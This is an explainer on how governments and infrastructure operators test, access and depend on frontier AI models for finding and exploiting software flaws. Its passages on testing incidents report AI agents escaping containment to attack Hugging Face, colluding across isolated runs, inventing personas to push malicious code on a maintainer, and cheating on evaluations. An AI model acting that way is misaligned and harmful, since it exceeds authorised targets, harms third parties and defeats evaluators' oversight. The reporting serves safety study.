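# Early access to frontier AI for cyber defence: how governments and critical infrastructure test, adopt and depend on it

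## What are these AI tools, and why do some defenders get them before the public?

Early access to frontier AI for cyber defence means letting selected organisations use the most capable AI models before the public can, or with fewer restrictions, so they can find and fix weaknesses in software. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence at the time. The same model can draft a contract and look for mistakes in an operating system's source code. The practice took its present form in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to a limited group of companies and software maintainers. OpenAI and Google have since done much the same with their own models.

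A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Much of computer security depends on whether the exploit or the patch exists first, and on how many machines have the patch installed.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

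OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. In 1998 its developers added an improvement to TCP, the protocol computers use to exchange data reliably over the internet. The improvement lets a receiving computer report exactly which stretches of data have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the gaps. OpenBSD's code keeps a list of those gaps. It checked that the end of each reported stretch was valid, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion positions away from the real one. This made the arithmetic overflow, so that two conditions that should never both be true were both evaluated as true. The code then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the empty list, and crashed the machine. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD computer could crash it repeatedly.

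*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model found this 27-year-old flaw. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, put a program's source code in a sealed computing environment without an internet connection. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then each examine a different file, with an instruction that amounts to "find a vulnerability". Each copy reads the code, guesses at a possible flaw, and runs the program to check. It then either reports nothing or writes a bug report with a demonstration exploit and the steps to reproduce it. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would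 be.

The step after discovery is triage, which means checking whether a reported vulnerability is real and how serious it is. A fresh copy of the model does this first, and Anthropic sends the most severe cases to human contractors. By April 2026, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The researchers worked mainly on memory errors, which automatic tools can confirm almost without fail, so agreement may be lower for flaws that such tools can't check.

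Disclosure means privately telling the software's maintainers about a flaw and giving them time to fix it before anyone publishes the details. Anthropic allows 90 days, then up to 45 more. For flaws still unpatched in April, it published only cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of its documents. Outsiders will later be able to use these to confirm what the company had at the time.

From here on, the pace depends on people, because maintainers have to understand the report, write a fix, test it and release it. OpenBSD's maintainers did so, but when Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Patching had become the industry's bigger bottleneck, according to *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, a Neowin news report from later in the year. Models now do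 part of this work too. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of its current security model, presents finding flaws and drafting fixes as the model's two main jobs.

A patch protects a machine only once its owner installs it. The wait is dangerous because anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Security researchers call a flaw that is known but not yet patched everywhere an N-day. Mythos Preview could also turn N-days into working exploits, so a model can speed up attackers while owners are still installing the patch, which is the step where it helps owners least.

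How long a patch takes to install depends on the kind of machine. Information technology (IT) covers an organisation's ordinary computer systems, such as laptops, servers, email and databases. Operational technology (OT) covers the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. An IT department can usually restart a laptop overnight. A water company that restarts a pump controller may have to stop the pump, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches for that controller years ago.

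OT matters most in critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and telecoms. A bank runs almost wholly on IT, while a hospital or a power station also depends on OT. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the ageing control systems of municipal waterworks and electric utilities among the fragile parts of American cyber defence, and recommends outside money and expertise for them.

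### Why the ability is dual-use

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. The bug report produced at the end of a discovery run is a clear example. It contains a demonstration that the flaw works and instructions for repeating it. A maintainer needs both to fix the flaw, but together they also give an attacker almost everything needed to exploit it.

Developers cannot easily separate defensive from offensive uses in training. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, although Anthropic did not set out to teach it. Those improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities, and lowered the skill that an attack requires. Turning a bug into a working exploit is a separate step that has always slowed attackers,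 as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* explains. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

Fuzzers, programs that feed millions of random inputs to other software and watch for crashes, are a somewhat reassuring precedent. When they came into wide use, people worried that attackers would benefit. Attackers did, but defenders now rely on fuzzers to protect much of the world's open-source code. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way "eventually", but concede that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The comparison is limited, because a fuzzer only reports a crash and a human expert still has to write the exploit. Fuzzers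 also miss many bugs. Automated tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, five million times without catching the error that Mythos Preview found there.

Developers try to prevent harm with safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with misuse. But an honest tester and a criminal may type the same request, so filtering requests isn't enough to separate them. Developers therefore also consider who is asking, and use partner lists and application forms to control access to the least restricted models.

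### Mythos Preview and the models after it

There were warnings before Anthropic announced Mythos. In December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice problems in breaking into computer systems, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. About two weeks before Anthropic's launch, a badly configured publishing system exposed a draft blog post about Mythos, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

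The launch followed on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic instead gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, with partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. By then the model had turned up serious flaws by the thousand, and no major operating system or web browser was free of them.

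Earlier models could also find flaws, but they could rarely exploit them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same task. It could also combine flaws, in one case linking four into an attack that broke through the protective layers of both a browser and the operating system beneath it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name this skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the restricted release in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

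Anthropic released a model with that level of ability to the public on 9 June, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). "Mythos-class" is Anthropic's term for a tier of models above its Opus tier. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released that day, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public version, Fable, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Approved defenders got Mythos, which came without the cyber restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) traces "fable" to the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", which is close in meaning to the Greek *mythos*.

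Anthropic introduced its current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. As before, Fable is open to all and Mythos is open to organisations that apply, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI released its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI made its restricted security model, GPT-6 Cyber, by separately training the earlier GPT-6 Astra for authorised vulnerability research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) adds that Google put vetted defenders first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

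"Early" access now means different things at different companies. Google gave defenders a model sooner than other customers. Anthropic gives defenders the same model as the public on the same day, but with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's most specialised security model is built on an older base than the model it now sells to everybody, GPT-6.2 Astra. That public model is also good at hacking: it completed all 12 tests on the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

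The institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects the US government's civilian networks and advises infrastructure operators. Platformer reported that Anthropic briefed CAISI and CISA on Mythos Preview before the April launch. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides under Executive Order 14409 which models have cyber capabilities that pass a classified threshold.

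### The head-start argument

The case for early access is an argument about time. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) the company describes its aim as equipping trusted defenders everywhere before attackers use offensive AI at scale. The argument has four premises:

1. Similar capability will soon spread to attackers.
2. Defenders can use the interval before it does.
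3. They can repair systems faster than attackers catch up.
4. Access can stay with defenders in the meantime.

If all four hold, attackers who finally get comparable models will find fewer flaws left to use.

The capability is likely to spread largely because of how it arose. If general progress in AI produced it, every developer that makes such progress will get it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April 2026 that open-weight models were "something like six months" from matching the leaders at finding bugs, which would mean October. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it and no company can monitor or refuse the user. When Mythos and GPT-5.5 led the field, CSIS reported that most assessments put China slightly less than a year from such capabilities or already in possession of them. The case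 for early access depends on a delay of moderate length. With no delay, defenders get no head start, and if the capability were never going to spread, the safest course might be to keep the models locked away. Governments can find out how long the delay is by measuring models' hacking ability.

Besides access to a model, a defender needs people who understand its findings and permission to run it on live systems. An operator of OT also needs somewhere to try it without stopping the plant. Organisations outside the programmes gain only indirectly, when a partner repairs software they also use. CSIS found that the strongest results in AI-enabled defence still came from controlled or pilot settings. Whether defenders can use early access therefore depends on the user, which may be a government agency in the United States or abroad, a bank, or an operator of power, water or hospital systems.

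The argument for early access looks weakest on repair, because few of the first flaws had patches in April. Much also depends on how many flaws there are. Stamos described an optimistic case, in which models have gone one step past human ability and face a "huge but finite" pool of flaws that defenders can exhaust, and a pessimistic one, in which every new model uncovers kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. In the pessimistic case, defenders and attackers start racing again with each release. Counting discovered flaws cannot show whether early access has made systems safer, since an attacker loses an opening only when somebody installs the patch.

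To limit access to defenders, companies must keep out impostors and people with stolen accounts, and protect the model's parameters from theft. In Platformer's view, the incentive to steal Anthropic's had just gone up significantly. Once a public version exists, its safeguards must hold too. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a method of using a model as if it had no safeguards, and AISI made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a brief early test. An approved user's model can also go beyond its authorised targets on its own. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. Whether access stays with defenders also depends partly on the terms of the companies'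 programmes and on what the US government asks of developers before release.

All four premises assume that access, once given, will continue. A defender that reorganises its work around one supplier's model is vulnerable if the supplier, or the supplier's government, switches the model off. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them, on a directive from the US government. That suspension and the small number of companies able to supply such models are both reasons to question the assumption.

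## How do governments measure a model's hacking ability?

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States give AI models hacking tasks and publish many of the results. The simplest tasks are isolated puzzles. Exploit-writing benchmarks use real flaws in real software. In cyber ranges, models must chain dozens of steps into one attack on a simulated network, and a few trials have used working systems. Officials want to learn how capable the best models are and how soon anyone will be able to download one as good, and the argument for giving defenders a head start depends on both.

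### Isolated puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small computer system and return a protected piece of data called the "flag". It may need to work out what a program does without seeing the source code, or exploit a flaw in a website. Scoring is easy because the flag is either right or wrong.

Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles. AISI reported that a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them on average across five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, so this limit caps how much the model can read and write.

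AISI also converts puzzle results into a measure of time, using a method it describes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Its staff timed human experts on over a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then calculate how long a puzzle can take a human expert before a given model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the limit was 16 minutes.

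In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean an almost sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI couldn't say by how much because it was running out of hard puzzles. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

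### Exploits for real flaws

Capture-the-flag designers usually plant the flaws themselves, but ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses real ones. Its 41 vulnerabilities all date from after 2023 and affect V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. This simulates an attacker who studies a new patch while owners are still installing it.

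CAISI scores models in stages. The model first has to reach the faulty code and crash the program. Later stages include reading and writing memory at will and controlling the order in which instructions run. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the target. CAISI counts 16 such achievements and reports the share a model reached across all the vulnerabilities.

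For the same report CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a benchmark it built from 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. GLM-5.2, the model under assessment, is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI compared it with three American models, whose developers keep the parameters private:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
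| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on puzzles and well behind it on exploits, so "the best hacking model" depends on the task.

A single percentage can also mislead readers about how severe a model's exploits are. In July 2026 CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, more than half of Mythos Preview's score, but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Small differences between scores mean little, since the joint assessment put GLM-5.2 at 24%, while CAISI had given it 21.4% earlier that month with a stated error of 0.9 points.

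OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data (contamination), so it built an internal version of the benchmark labelled June–August 2026. Any benchmark made from public flaws and patches has this problem, so testers have to keep replacing the flaws.

### A simulated company network

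Puzzles and exploit benchmarks test one skill at a time. An intruder in a real company's network has to find the machines on it, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and keep track of it all for hours or days. AISI built its cyber ranges to test whether a model can do this without human help.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers and servers in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, usually with ten attempts. AISI reports the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end.

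The test network has no human defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalised for setting off a security alert. The designers also build in a route to the end of the test. American developers' misuse filters are off for these tests because AISI and CAISI want to know the most a model can do.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI then received a later version of the model, which finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. An early test can therefore underestimate a model that its developer is still improving. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

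By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly released American models had finished the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the range once. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

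AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-security authority. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Both Astra models found their own routes through the network, so their success can't be explained by their following a planted route, as success on The Last Ones could be. AISI has not yet tested other companies' newest models on Zero Energy, so the results can't yet be used to rank suppliers.

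### The gap before anyone can download it

Governments also use these tests to estimate the head start, by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI (2026) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this estimate did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

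AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved defenders in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters about five months later, in November.

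CAISI's estimates are similar. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI (2026) estimated that an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lagged by about 8 months, though that figure covers general ability as well as hacking.

CAISI compares models that took different tests using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

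Four to seven months is a short time for repairs. Anthropic's disclosure policy gives maintainers up to 135 days (about four and a half months) for a single flaw, and owners still have to install the patch after that.

### What American developers let CAISI do

CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It downloaded GLM-5.2, for example, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. To test an unreleased closed model, it needs the developer to give it access.

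Five large American developers have agreed to give CAISI access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased.

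Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes the earlier agreements as voluntary, and NIST hopes the new ones will lead to voluntary product improvements. A developer that receives a worrying result may therefore decide for itself what to change. The public also sees little of this work. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluate Chinese models and include American ones for comparison. The public sees even less of the classified benchmark that the NSA uses under Executive Order 14409.

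### Real systems, and Senator Warner's claim

Some testers have moved from simulations to real software and networks. Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, runs FrontierCyber, a private set of 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it failed 140 of the FrontierCyber challenges, so FrontierCyber can still measure improvement in later models.

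*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, goes further and reports that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network alone, from scanning the target to taking control of the network. Booz Allen has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells cyber-security services to the US government and the report urges that government to speed up spending on AI attack and defence. But the report is right that testing only the model will understate what an attacker can do with it, because attackers also use tools and software that lets the model act for hours unsupervised.

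On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release.

No one at the hearing could confirm it for the NSA. The witnesses named in the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research group AI Now. The available confirmation came later from an anonymous US official, who told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic, through Project Glasswing, to test highly sensitive government systems. According to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in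 classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Mythos found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, helped spread the quotation and then qualified it. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he wrote that it would be a mistake to take it literally, and that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official later told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses.

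The official who spoke to the AP confirmed that Mythos found flaws, but not that it broke in. Nobody has published how many systems the red team tried, what access it started with or how much its human members did. Without those details, the episode can't be compared with a score from a cyber range. It is reasonable to believe that Mythos quickly found flaws in some classified systems, but the only public support for the claim that it broke into nearly all of them is Warner's recollection of a conversation.

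Other sceptics doubted that Mythos was special. More than 100 cyber-security experts and company leaders called it "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", in a letter opposing the restrictions that Washington had by then placed on Anthropic's models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the argument that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of tests. CAISI's July figures support this for puzzles but not for exploits, where Mythos Preview led by more than 16 points. By December the argument mattered less because GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the same exploit benchmark.

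### From a test score to a real attack

Some features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. On The Last Ones, a model can set off alerts at every step and still finish, whereas a company with a security team may notice an intruder at the third step and disconnect the machine. The model also starts inside the network. For its tests, AISI removed filters that a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get past. Kimi K3's own safeguards offer less protection, since they did not stop it from attempting attacks in AISI and CAISI's tests.

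Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI uses simple supporting software and limits the number of tokens so that it can compare models over time, but criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services are not bound by that limit. AISI expects recent models to do better with more than the 100 million tokens it allows on The Last Ones. In a July post, it added that raising such limits changes both which tasks a model can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

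Cheating is another source of error. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut gets the same mark as one that did the hacking, unless someone checks the record of its actions.

These errors don't fully cancel out. The scores are still good evidence of which of two models is stronger and how quickly models are improving, because most of the errors affect every model in a test. They can't show how likely a particular hospital or bank is to be hacked, because that also depends on its defences and on who wants to attack it.

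Developers still have to decide what to do on such evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" ability in Astra, a model then still in development. One description of that level is a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but being unable to rule it out is a sensible reason for caution when a company is about to release a model.

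For anyone deciding whether to give defenders early access, the largest omission in these tests is defensive skill. ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and the ranges all score models on breaking in, and give no marks for writing a patch that works, sorting real bug reports from false ones, or spotting an intruder. The closest to a defensive test among CAISI's published results is SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 489 software problems, most of which have nothing to do with security. Mythos Preview scored 89.6% on it and GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, a far narrower gap than on ExploitBench. If repairing vulnerabilities resembles ordinary bug-fixing, defenders may lose less by using a weaker model than the attack scores suggest, but these tests don't show whether it does.

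### The danger of running the tests

Testers have to let a model attack something to find out how well it attacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left a test environment in which OpenAI was evaluating their cyber ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their tests.

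AISI had its own incident the same month, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). Its staff were comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several online personas to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

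No agent escaped in AISI's case. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty instructions are only part of the explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions. AISI could not determine to what extent the agent believed the exercise was fictional.

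AISI has changed how it designs tests. Internet access used to be the default on cyber ranges, but evaluators must now justify it for each test. The July alert came from general security monitoring, three days after the misbehaviour began, so AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Staff also check that each task has a legitimate solution. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to limit in advance what it could reach.

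Newer models have not made containment easier. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. But tighter containment can make tests less realistic. A model cut off from the internet lacks resources that a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. AISI is trying to keep some of that realism by closely controlling connections. Operators of power or water systems will face a similar trade-off when they try these models near their own equipment, where a mistake could stop a pump.

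## How do the AI companies' early-access programmes work?

Once a developer knows roughly how well its model can hack, it has to decide who may use it. Differential access is a policy of giving defenders better access to the model than other people. It goes further than ordinary safeguards, which only block criminal use. The developer also has to work out which defenders would do the most good with the model, and whether they have the staff and money to use it.

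The policy has three broad forms. A developer can "promote access" by spreading the model as widely as it can, perhaps by publishing it or subsidising it for hospitals. This suits a model that would give attackers little they don't already have. A developer can "manage access" by checking customers' identities, allowing some to do more than others, and monitoring how they use the model. Or it can "deny by default", refusing everyone except a selected few. In the extreme case, only the developer and a government can use the model, and they might run test attacks for other organisations as a service.

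The choice also depends on how many people would suffer if the defender failed, and on how well the defender could use the model and protect it from theft. The maker of an operating system is a "keystone defender", because it has skilled staff and its fixes reach everybody who runs the system. A rural water company is a "low-maturity critical actor". People depend on it, but it may have no security staff, so access to a powerful model would help it little without training and money. Independent researchers and small security firms are "lower-criticality force multipliers". Few people would be affected if their own systems failed, but the flaws they report and the tools they write help many others.

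### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic's initial approach was close to "deny by default", and it gave access almost entirely to keystone defenders. On 7 April 2026 it named 11 launch partners for Project Glasswing: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

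Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A million lines of code is roughly ten million tokens, so reading it once would cost about $250, and a thorough search reads the same files many times. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The donation was small compared with the credits, given that the bottleneck in April was maintainers' time rather than the supply of bug reports.

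Under the launch terms, the partners committed to little in return. They would share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able". Anthropic took on a firmer duty to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any fixes it could disclose. The announcement did not oblige partners to tell anyone else about flaws in their own products.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, with more from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware than before. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Very few water companies serve that many, but a company whose software runs in thousands of waterworks might qualify,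 and many of the new members were such suppliers. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 through security companies that build on it, and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

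On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which anyone with a paid account can apply to join. The company's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers. All three give access to Anthropic's best models, including Mythos 5.2, and the tier determines how much the safeguards allow.

Defense Access covers work such as triage, malware analysis and responding to a break-in. Individuals can apply, including open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. They must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

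Red Team Access is for organisations with their own red teams and for specialist testing firms, and covers up to 75 people in each. An organisation with its own red team must prove that it has a serious security programme, that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance, and that its testers are skilled. A specialist firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Staff need background checks and must work on devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but heavy demand has made reviews slower.

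Specialized Access allows up to 25 people per organisation to test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application jointly with the US government and sets no target time for the review. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic expects Defense Access to be sufficient for most infrastructure operators. Glasswing's members moved straight into this top tier without needing new approval for current models.

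In an October version of the guide, Anthropic also listed reasons for turning an organisation down. It considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

Members must normally let Anthropic keep a record of their sessions, and its staff review cases that automatic checks flag as suspicious. This helps catch impostors, but it also means that details of a bank's unpatched flaws may be stored on a supplier's computers, where they would be valuable to a thief. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible members store the records in cloud infrastructure they control.

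### OpenAI's tiers

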